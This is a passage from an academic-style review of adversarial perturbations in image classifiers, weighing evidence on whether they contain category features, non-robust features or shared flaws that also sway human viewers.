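Researchers can also bring out recognisable content by requiring a perturbation to work on many images. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any photograph. To make one for "bird", the attack searches for the pattern that most increases the average probability of "bird" across a set of photographs. The pattern can't rely on details of any one photograph, such as a branch shaped like a wing.

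Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with ordinary targeted ones, which an attack computes for one image at a time. When magnified, the universal perturbations appeared to contain dog and cat heads, birds and the outlines of cars, while the ordinary ones were incomprehensible. The researchers cut out random square patches and measured how often each patch alone made the network give the target answer. The most effective patches were the easiest to recognise. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the picture, but the effect of ordinary ones fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

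So far this supports the category-feature view, because a real feature such as a bird's head is still recognisable when it moves. The researchers then tested how much a network could learn about real categories from each kind of perturbation. They perturbed each training photograph towards a random category and relabelled it with that category, so that a boat perturbed towards "bird" became an example of a bird. The photographs' original content was now unrelated to the labels, so a new network could learn only from the perturbations. They tested the networks on unperturbed photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. The network trained on ordinary perturbations was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the one trained on universal perturbations.

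Park and colleagues also varied how many images a single perturbation had to work on. Accuracy in the relabelling test fell from 74.5% with one image to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Recognisable shapes became obvious only at about 64 images or more, by which point most of the useful signal had gone. Since the networks learned least from the perturbations with the most recognisable content, that content can't be the main reason they learned so much from ordinary perturbations.

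The transfer results also fit this view poorly. Universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones to both networks that Park and colleagues tried, in every category. If transfer came mainly from recognisable features, universal perturbations should have transferred better, because theirs are more recognisable. Universal perturbations can transfer widely when an attack uses more networks. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) compared universal perturbations made using one network with others made using a pool of 64, and tested both on networks outside the pool. The average relative loss of accuracy was 48.4% with one network and 75.6% with the pool. But these perturbations had no target category, so their success is not evidence that they contain features of one.

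None of this measures what people respond to. A person might ignore the unnameable patterns that networks learn from and react only to a faint bird's head. But the 2018 and 2023 experiments used perturbations computed separately for each photograph, and in Park and colleagues' comparison that was the kind without recognisable content. (Their ordinary perturbations came from a single network, though, and ensembles may do better.)

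In the mirrored control from 2023, the effect on people depended partly on position. The results on shifting link a strong dependence on position in networks to the less recognisable kind of perturbation, so the human result is weak evidence for recognisable parts.

### Guessing the network's label

If adversarial images contain real features of their target, people should be able to work out the target by looking. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess what the machine had answered. In one experiment they asked only "What is this?"

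They used five sets of images. Two contained "fooling" images, which are made from scratch rather than from a photograph. One of these sets had synthetic patterns that a network classifies as a bagel or a pinwheel, and the other had coloured dots like television static. The remaining three sets were handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface.

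Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed. The table gives both figures.

| Images | Answers to choose from | People who agreed more than chance | Average agreement | Chance |
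|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 synthetic patterns | Network's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns | Network's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same patterns, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 images like television static | The 8 images, for a given label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
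| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label and a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 objects with an altered surface | Network's label and a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two columns of results give very different impressions. In the third row, participants who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half or more of the images. Still, 10% is about five times the chance rate, and the averages exceed chance in every row, so people do get something from these images.

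Zhou and Firestone suggest that the images may truly share core visual features with the objects that networks label them as. They compare the experience to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and they don't claim that people recognise the objects. A network can't express that distinction because it must pick the best label available, and a forced choice puts people in the same position.

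They also limit their claim, doubting that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even in a forced choice. Their "knowable noise" conjecture covers attacks that are visible, transfer, survive changes to the image, and fool a system with human-level accuracy. They expect such attacks to tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target.

### What happens when the other answers are better

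Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by simple cues such as colour. One image, which a network had confidently labelled a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is easy to guess if the other answers don't suggest anything orange or curved, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, which can all share that feature. They did the same for nine other images.

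People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement fell to 28.5% with the competing alternatives. The network had assigned its labels more than 99% confidence, out of a thousand possible labels.

The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the best and worst of five fooling images that a network had classified with equal confidence. New participants agreed with the network more often than chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst. In the original data, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 synthetic patterns. Most participants chose the network's label for only one pattern, an image of a chain-link fence, which they consider hardly adversarial because it more or less shows what the label says. When the researchers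 generated new static-like images with a gradient attack, agreement was at chance overall and above chance for no single image.

Their last experiment tests the argument from transfer, using 20 fooling images that ten networks labelled confidently and in nearly the same way. If transfer between networks were a good sign of real category features, people should have agreed more with these labels. People beat chance by about as much as before when the alternative labels were random, and did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. This result counts against the "knowable noise" conjecture but doesn't refute it, because the researchers selected the images for transfer and not for surviving rotation or rescaling.

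The competing labels made the test harsh because the researchers picked them by eye for sharing a feature with the image. A feature that was real evidence for a category, but too weak to identify it, would also fail. Suppose an orange curve appears in 60% of volcano photographs, 50% of lighter photographs and 2% of bagel photographs. Someone who sees only the curve and has to choose between "volcano" and "bagel", with no other reason to prefer either, should choose "volcano" with a confidence of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%. If the choice is between "volcano" and "lighter", the same curve supports "volcano" with a confidence of only 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55%.

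A modest version of the category-feature view is still possible. An adversarial image can contain simple cues, such as a colour, a curve or a repeated shape, that fit the target better than some other answers. Such cues could tip a choice between two options, and the human experiments offered only two answers or two pictures, so stronger cues weren't needed to sway people. Dujmović and colleagues consider the small 2018 effect consistent with cues of this kind. These studies give little support to the bolder version, in which people detect something that belongs specifically to cats or sheep.

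Even the modest version of this view relies on evidence from images unlike the photographs in question, which have a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The synthetic patterns and the static contain no photograph. The corner patches are plainly visible, and the attack on the digits sometimes altered 14% of the pixels. The faint patterns might contain weaker cues of the same type, or none that a person could use.

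### From a recovered feature to a viewer's choice

The averaging experiments also don't show that category features influence people. A participant sees a single perturbation on top of a photograph, but the tyre or the crest becomes visible only after a computer averages thousands of perturbations to remove the noise. A feature recovered this way may be too faint in any one perturbation to influence a participant.

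Perturbations could still sway people by adding real category features, even if those features are hard to see. People don't have to be able to name a cue for it to affect a forced choice. The visual system also combines signals from neighbouring points, which would weaken fine speckle more than a broad outline. A feature that we can't make out in a magnified perturbation might therefore still have a small effect, and the effect on people was small.

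But averaging keeps everything that the networks have in common, whether or not anyone can recognise it. We can write the perturbation from network i as

Vᵢ = c + u + nᵢ

where c is the shared content that people can recognise, u is shared content that they can't, and nᵢ is specific to the network. Averaging removes most of nᵢ and leaves c + u. Recognising a shark or a crest in the result shows that c is not zero. It tells us nothing about the size of u, which could include patterns that genuinely predict the category as well as the traces of a defect common to all 270 networks. Menn and colleagues accept that their findings don't rule out other factors in how perturbations fool networks. The same holds for people, since the average would look just as recognisable if most of the human effect came from u.

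## The view that people also use non-robust features

Some of the patterns that networks share may predict a category without looking like anything to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on such patterns. Training rewards a network only for correct answers, so it uses any pattern that helps, not just those people recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears. If people respond to the same patterns, a perturbation could sway them by adding real evidence for a category, even though they couldn't describe that evidence.

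### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any calculation that takes an image and returns a number. A score for how furry an image looks would be one. They consider two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural images. A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

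E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over natural images x and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so a useful feature is one that agrees with the label on average. The feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it passes a harder test:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here an attacker picks the most harmful allowed perturbation δ for each image before the average is taken. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, even when γ is zero. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but small perturbations can make it indicate the wrong category.

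These definitions don't involve human viewers. They also depend on which perturbations the attacker is allowed to use, so a feature could be robust at ε = 2 and non-robust at ε = 16.

### A hundred weak clues

A toy example shows how one small change can reverse some features and barely affect others. One strong feature has a mean of +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A hundred weak features each have a mean of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the category, and a standard deviation of 1. All the features follow bell curves and vary independently.

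A single weak feature gives the right category only 54% of the time. Averaging the hundred weak features keeps the mean at 0.1 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1. The mean is then one standard deviation from zero, so the average is right 84% of the time. The strong feature's mean is two standard deviations from zero, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

Now let an attacker move every feature by 0.2 towards the other category.

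| What the classifier uses | Mean before | Accuracy before | Mean after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 1.0 | 97.7% | 0.8 | 94.5% |
| The average of the weak features | 0.1 | 84% | −0.1 | 16% |
| Both, weighted for the best accuracy on ordinary examples | – | 98.7% | – | 83.7% |

After rescaling, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.89, which falls to 0.72 under attack. The usefulness of the weak features' average falls from 0.71 to −0.71, so the average is useful but non-robust. A classifier trained for accuracy should still use it, because it raises accuracy on ordinary examples from 97.7% to 98.7% and does harm only under attack.

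After the attack, the weak features have a mean of −0.1, the same as in a real member of the other category. The perturbation has therefore added features of the target category, as the category-feature view holds, but nobody could name these features.

The attack also moves the strong feature by 0.2. If two versions of one photograph are moved by 0.2 in opposite directions, their strong features differ by 0.4, and the photograph's own variation cancels out because both versions share it. Someone who ignored the weak features could still tend to choose correctly when comparing the two. A small bias in people's choices therefore doesn't show that they use non-robust features.

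### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, using the relabelling test that Park and colleagues later applied to universal perturbations. They perturbed each training photograph towards a target category and gave it that category's label, so that it looked mislabelled to people. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs.

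They chose the targets at random in one data set, as in Park and colleagues' version, and by a fixed rule in the other. That rule might label every dog a "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes in the second data set would learn that dog-shaped things are cats, so it would misclassify real dogs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The original study also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs.

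| Training images | CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Crawford and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet (Ilyas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The new networks learned to recognise real cats by training on images that were labelled "cat" but didn't look like cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain. If they had contained only a pattern absent from real photographs, a network could have learned it from the altered images but would have had to guess on the unaltered test photographs.

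With random targets, the attack in the toy example moves the strong feature by 0.2 towards the new label, and a network could learn a little from that leak. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh, who found that such leakage can account for only a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule deals with the problem more directly, because the strong feature then strongly indicates the wrong category. The best possible classifier trained on the toy example under a fixed rule would rely on the reversed strong feature and get only 12% of ordinary examples right, compared with 50% for guessing. The real networks did much better than guessing, so they must have relied on non-robust features more heavily than the toy classifier does.

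Under the definitions, a feature can be useful and non-robust even if its fragile part carries no information. A furriness score added to a large multiple of some meaningless speckle might qualify, for example. The experiment also rules out this case because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, a network trained on perturbations that changed only the speckle would not have recognised real photographs.

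Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to study transfer. They trained five network designs on a fixed-rule data set whose perturbations came from a single network. The designs that learned most from the data set were also fooled most often by that network's perturbations. This suggests that perturbations transfer when two learners rely on similar non-robust features. The second learner could in principle be a person. But the result doesn't show that all perturbations work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some carry no useful features.

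### Why incomprehensible features might still sway people

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", which, taken literally, suggests that perturbations should have no effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues mention a stronger proposal, that the human visual pathway filters out the signal in perturbations. The bias they measured is small, but it is evidence against complete filtering.

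The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a cue that nobody can name can still affect a forced choice. Human perception also determines which perturbations count as small. If people relied heavily on some pattern, reversing it would make the picture look like a different object, and researchers would no longer call the change small. In practice, then, non-robust features are the ones that people give little, but not necessarily zero, weight.

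Veerabadran and colleagues give roughly this account. They distinguish a predominant signal, from the original object, from a subordinate one, from the perturbation. The subordinate signal determines a network's answer, while people nearly always follow the predominant signal unless it can't help them with the task. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to "higher-order statistics of natural images".

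Low-order statistics describe single pixels or pairs of pixels. Examples include an image's average brightness and how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be. Higher-order statistics describe relations among many pixels at once, such as how short edges tend to line up along a contour.

The main argument for this interpretation comes from a version of Experiment 4 that used two kinds of network. Convolutional networks scan an image with small local filters, an idea taken from the visual cortex. Self-attention networks cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other, which does not resemble the visual system. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with self-attention ones. Both rates were reliably above 50%, but they did not differ reliably from each other. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks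 respond alike mainly because of the statistics of images rather than a brain-like network design.

The experiment counts against an explanation based on brain-like design. It gives less support to the positive claim, because the two networks shared their training data and the task of sorting photographs into categories that people had chosen, and either could be the source of the agreement. "Higher-order statistics" is also a broad term that covers both fur texture and the outline of an ear. The interpretation is therefore compatible with the category-feature view, and it becomes a separate explanation only with the added claim that people use patterns they can't name.

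We can estimate how much less weight people would have to give the perturbation than the unseen network does. If each choice depends on a signal plus normally distributed noise, people's 52% rate of matching choices at ε = 2 corresponds to a signal of 0.05 standard deviations. The network's 85.3% corresponds to a signal of 1.05 standard deviations, about 21 times as large.

In the toy example, someone who gave the weak features a twentieth of their optimal weight would be right on 97.9% of ordinary examples and 94.2% of perturbed ones. Someone who ignored the weak features would be right on 97.7% and 94.5%. It would be very hard to tell these two people apart in an ordinary naming task. The difference could show when two pictures contain the same object and the strong feature gives hardly any reason to prefer either.

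Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people may give non-robust features less weight than networks do, besides the brain's feedback connections and richer visual experience. People use vision for many purposes, while these networks only classify, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on several tasks at once resist perturbations better. People also represent a scene as separate objects in three dimensions, and networks with some of these abilities seem to be more robust too.

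### What the revised account predicts

If people use the same non-robust features as networks but give them much less weight, several things should follow:

- A perturbation towards "cat" should make people favour "cat" over "dog" as well as over "truck", since non-robust features can separate similar categories too.
- People should still lean towards the target category when a perturbation contains no recognisable parts, such as the tyre and the crest that appeared in averaged perturbations.
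- At equal size, perturbations that teach a new network more about real cats should sway people more. Perturbations that carry no useful features should not sway them towards the target.
- People should make slight use of the same patterns in unaltered photographs.

The third prediction could separate this account from the category-feature view. In Park and colleagues' relabelling test, ordinary perturbations taught a network much more than universal ones, though the universal ones contained more recognisable shapes. Ordinary perturbations should sway people more than universal ones of the same size if people mainly use non-robust features, and less if they mainly use recognisable features. Experiments 1 to 4 did not include this comparison.

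The account also has to explain why mirroring a perturbation weakened its effect on people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give some reason to expect non-robust patterns to depend on position. They compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 2,140 of them, or 4.3%, the standard network was wrong and the robust one right. The researchers suggest that non-robust cues misled the standard network in these cases. (This doesn't conflict with calling such cues useful, because usefulness is an average. In the toy example, the weak features point the wrong way on 16% of ordinary examples.)

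The researchers then took the fine detail from these photographs and used it to replace the fine detail in photographs that both networks had recognised. If the detail misled the standard network wherever it appeared, the network should have given the new images the same wrong labels. It did so for only 0.17% of random pairs, with a thousand possible labels. When they put the fine detail back into its own photograph, the network gave its original wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The detail therefore seems to mislead the network only in combination with the larger shapes around it, and such a pattern could easily lose its effect when mirrored.

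A second result is weaker evidence. Removing the fine detail from the 2,140 photographs raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%. But the researchers had selected photographs that this network got wrong, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. The study also didn't test people.

### Fragments of features that people recognise

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features, treated so far as separate kinds of pattern, often overlap. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger patterns that people do recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation can alter the small piece without changing the rest of the animal, so the change looks meaningless. Other non-robust features might respond to quirks of the data set unrelated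 to the animal.

To test for overlap, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images designed to keep only robust features. To make such an image from a photograph of a dog, they took an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog. If robust and non-robust features did not overlap, networks trained on the non-robust ones should have done no better than chance. Networks trained on images relabelled by a fixed rule should have done even worse, because they had learned to associate robust features with the wrong labels.

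The table gives the range of accuracies over test images made with four robust networks. ImageNet-9 is a smaller-sized version of the nine-group data.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 56–80% | 47–76% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 11–14% | 22–24% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The overlap is clear on ImageNet-9. On CIFAR-10 the fixed-rule network did only slightly better than guessing, but still better than we would expect if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

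Springer and colleagues also found that robust features are more similar across networks than non-robust ones. As they expected from this, targeted perturbations transferred far better from a slightly robust network than from a standard one.

If this is right, the disagreement between the two views of human choices is partly about scale. Someone who responds to the fine texture of a dog's nose without being able to identify it is using a non-robust feature, but also part of something they would recognise if they saw more of it. This would explain how averaging could turn speckle-like perturbations into recognisable shapes. It would also suggest a plausible way for human vision to pick up non-robust features, since it already has to process noses and whiskers.

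Crawford and colleagues found more evidence of overlap, and their results complicate the earlier test. They built a training set from a robust network's features and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The new network's accuracy under attack was 42.2% at ε = 3 and 2.0% at ε = 8, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the robust network. The two should have been about equally robust if the images had contained only robust features. When the researchers rebuilt images from the new network's features, most looked like the starting photographs and showed little sign of the target category, as happens with a standard network.

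Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features can contain useful non-robust ones, and that the training method helps determine which of them a network uses. This agrees with Springer and colleagues, but it also means that test images meant to contain only robust features probably contain non-robust ones too. A network trained on non-robust features might recognise such images because these features are parts of the robust ones or because the procedure failed to remove them, and we can't tell which from the accuracies in the table.

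### Whether the features help anyone except a classifier

The relabelling experiments show that non-robust features help a network that learns to match photographs to labels, but people also learn to see in other ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of learning, and they tested three that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of one photograph. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images.

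Li and colleagues built their non-robust images differently from the relabelled sets above, starting with an unrelated photograph and changing it until a standard network responded to it as it did to the intended image. They trained on these images with each method, added a simple classifier, and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. They judged each kind of feature by its worst result across the methods, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With labels alone, the corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments were 0.854 and 0.823.

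They also found that perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to a meaningless pattern planted in training images to make a network give a chosen answer.

The comparison goes too far, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs, while non-robust features do occur in them. If they didn't, the networks trained on relabelled images would have failed the test. The low scores may also reflect how the images in this experiment were made. They mostly show the unrelated photograph they started from, with the useful pattern added faintly on top. Training without labels does little to make a network encode the faint pattern and much more to make it encode the visible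 object. A poor score therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the images, because the network may have failed to encode it.

Li and colleagues' study bears on people because human vision might also ignore non-robust features. If perturbations mainly affect learners trained with labels, they should affect people only weakly, since people get labels for only a tiny part of what they see. The measured effect on people is weak. The results therefore make it harder to believe that people rely much on non-robust features in everyday vision.

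A recent study of medical images adds a reason why a visual system might learn to give these features less weight. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with five kinds of medical image and a limit of ε = 4. The resulting networks did well above chance on all five. On tissue images they reached 59% when guessing would give 11%, and on chest X-rays for pneumonia they reached 82% when guessing would give 50%. (These figures give every category equal importance, whatever its size.)

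The researchers then blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images. On most data sets, the networks trained only on non-robust features fell almost to chance. Robust networks held up better than standard ones on every data set except the pneumonia X-rays. On retinal scans, for example, the standard network scored 83% on clean images and the robust one 73%, but on degraded images the standard network scored 28% and the robust one 61%.

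This suggests that many non-robust features are also fragile under ordinary changes, which does not follow from the definition because it concerns only changes chosen by an attacker. People see objects through rain, in poor light and out of the corner of the eye, so patterns that disappear with a little blur would rarely help them. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers tested only one network design. The perturbations in the 2023 human experiments may also be less fragile than usual, because the attack had to work on rotated, shrunken and shifted images.

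### Real features or artefacts of processing

A pattern can reliably predict a category without being a feature of the things in it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which comes from the method of processing but can still be useful for prediction.

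One of his examples is lens flare. The bright shapes in a photograph taken towards the sun show where the light is and how strong it is, but they depend as much on the lens as on the sun, and nobody standing in the scene would see them. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

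A network could learn to detect the sun from lens flares alone and then do well on new photographs taken with similar lenses, so lens flare would pass a version of the relabelling test. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues therefore show that non-robust features aren't just noise, but they can't rule out that these features are predictive artefacts.

Buckner also warns against assuming that a feature is an artefact because people can't see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and see striking patterns on feathers that look plain to most people. A network might likewise detect real features that we miss.

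Two papers describe how networks could produce such artefacts. When a network needs to represent more features than it has dimensions, it lets their representations overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how activating one feature then partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

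Suppose a network's representation of "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other features. A perturbation that raises each of those features by 0.5 would raise the network's reading for "dog" by 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1, without adding anything dog-like to the image.

If perturbations worked only by such interference, a new network trained on relabelled images should have learned nothing about real dogs. The accuracies of 33% to 88% show that many perturbations do more than interfere. The two explanations can still overlap. If a network tends to store features together when they occur together in photographs, the features that interfere with "dog" will often be ones that accompany real dogs. The first of these papers treats whether networks suppress interference or make good use of it as an open question.

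Crawford and colleagues' measurements leave the same ambiguity. They counted a perturbation as changing features of the data if it also shifted the outputs of four networks with the same design but different starting weights. By this measure, nearly all successful perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 changed such features. But an artefact that this design always produces would also shift the outputs of all four networks.

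Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify useful non-robust features and trace each type to the design choices that cause it. They could check whether a feature lets us control the thing under study, although this test is hard to apply to photographs, since even repainting an ear in a picture doesn't change the cat. They could also look for the same feature with many different methods, because an artefact of one method should not appear in the others.

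Experiments on people can serve as one of those other methods. A brain differs from an image classifier in materials, training and purposes, so a pattern that affects both is less likely to be an artefact of one network design. However, as Buckner notes, some of the networks' basic operations imitate cells in the visual cortex, and similar filters could produce similar artefacts in both.

Finding such a shared artefact would not settle whether people are making a mistake. If the pattern is still correlated with cats in ordinary photographs, it is evidence for "cat" however it arises, and someone who leans towards "cat" because of it is using that evidence. To show a shared flaw, researchers would need to find patterns that sway both people and networks but do not predict the category at all.

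## The view that perturbations exploit a shared flaw

On the shared-flaw view, a person who leans towards "cat" because of a perturbation makes the same error as the network, since nothing in the picture supports that answer.

### The case for shared illusions

Elsayed and colleagues come closest to this view. They describe their results as "a new class of illusions" common to networks and the brain, and see "remarkable similarities" in how the two fail. They define an adversarial example as an image designed to cause a mistake, and assume that a small perturbation doesn't change what a picture really shows. By that standard, a person and a network that both call a perturbed cat a dog are equally mistaken.

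A shared flaw is plausible because neural networks and human vision resemble each other. Elsayed and colleagues cite findings that activity in a network's deeper layers predicts activity in the primate visual pathway. Systems that process images in similar ways could also make similar errors. Optical illusions show that perceptual errors can be systematic, since most people misperceive them in the same way.

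Suppose people and machines both detect fur with filters that respond to short, fine edges and also, weakly, to a faint checkerboard. Photographs of cats contain this checkerboard no more often than photographs of trucks do, so it doesn't predict cats and is neither a category feature nor a non-robust feature. Adding it to a picture would still increase the filters' response and make both people and machines lean towards "cat".

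In a forced choice, people would respond to the checkerboard as they would to a trace of real fur, so the evidence for or against a shared flaw has to come mainly from studies of networks and neurons.

### Why imperfect classifiers have errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a reason to expect small harmful perturbations in any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy pictures. Their geometric argument has four steps:

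1. Take a picture that the classifier gets right, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n numbers. Nearly all the noisy copies end up at about the same ℓ2 distance from the original, σ√n, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere around it.
2. Suppose the classifier is a weighted sum. A flat boundary then separates its right answers from its wrong ones and cuts a cap off the sphere. The cap's share of the surface is the error rate on noisy copies, μ.
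3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass very close to the centre, where the original picture is.
4. The distance from the original to the nearest error is d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. On the 0 to 255 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels, and reaching the nearest error takes a change of about one level per number if the change is spread evenly.

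Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula, which assumes a flat boundary, fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network made 1% errors and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Training on noisy pictures also made networks moderately more resistant to attacks, and training on attacked pictures made them more accurate on noisy ones.

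A classical theorem lets Ford and colleagues drop the assumption of a flat boundary. For any classifier that errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem would also apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. People make mistakes in heavy noise, so small changes to many noisy pictures should be able to change their answers. However, the theorem covers only noisy pictures. For clean ones, the argument depends on the measurements from networks, and nobody can run the same search on a person.

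Even if people have such errors nearby, they need not be the same errors that networks have. The formula gives the distance to an error but not its direction. If two classifiers have flat boundaries at the same distance from a picture, and the shortest routes to them are separated by an angle θ, then the shortest perturbation that reaches the first boundary covers only a fraction cos θ of the distance to the second. For two unrelated directions among 3,072 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/55, so the perturbation would fool the first classifier but go less than 2% of the way towards fooling the second. A perturbation can transfer only if something aligns the two directions, and similar error rates don't do that.

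Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a further reason to doubt that people and networks make the same errors. They studied a controlled visual task with a known boundary between the categories. With very large training sets, a network's ordinary errors tended to fall near that boundary, on pictures that are also harder for people. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers limited the attack to pictures within the task's natural range, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary errors on difficult pictures. People may well share a network's errors on difficult pictures, but most adversarial errors did not resemble those.

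### Perturbations that carry no features

A shared flaw requires perturbations that work without adding evidence for the target. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that such perturbations exist for networks. The attack adds a second goal to the usual one and minimises

L(f, x + δ, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true label)

Here L is a network's error relative to the given label. The network under attack is f, and the fᵢ are ten copies of it with the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the target label, while the second keeps the copies on the true label. The search therefore avoids any pattern that would also push the copies towards the target.

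Nakkiran compared this attack with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, then ran the relabelling test with a fixed rule that changed every label to the next category.

| Result | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target answer | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives the target answer | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling test: accuracy on the true categories | 23.7% | 2.5% |
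| Relabelling test: answers that follow the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Guessing would score 10% in the last two rows. The 2.5% score is lower because the new network learned from the visible, mislabelled objects. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test with random targets, accuracy was 11.3%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the real categories from the perturbations.

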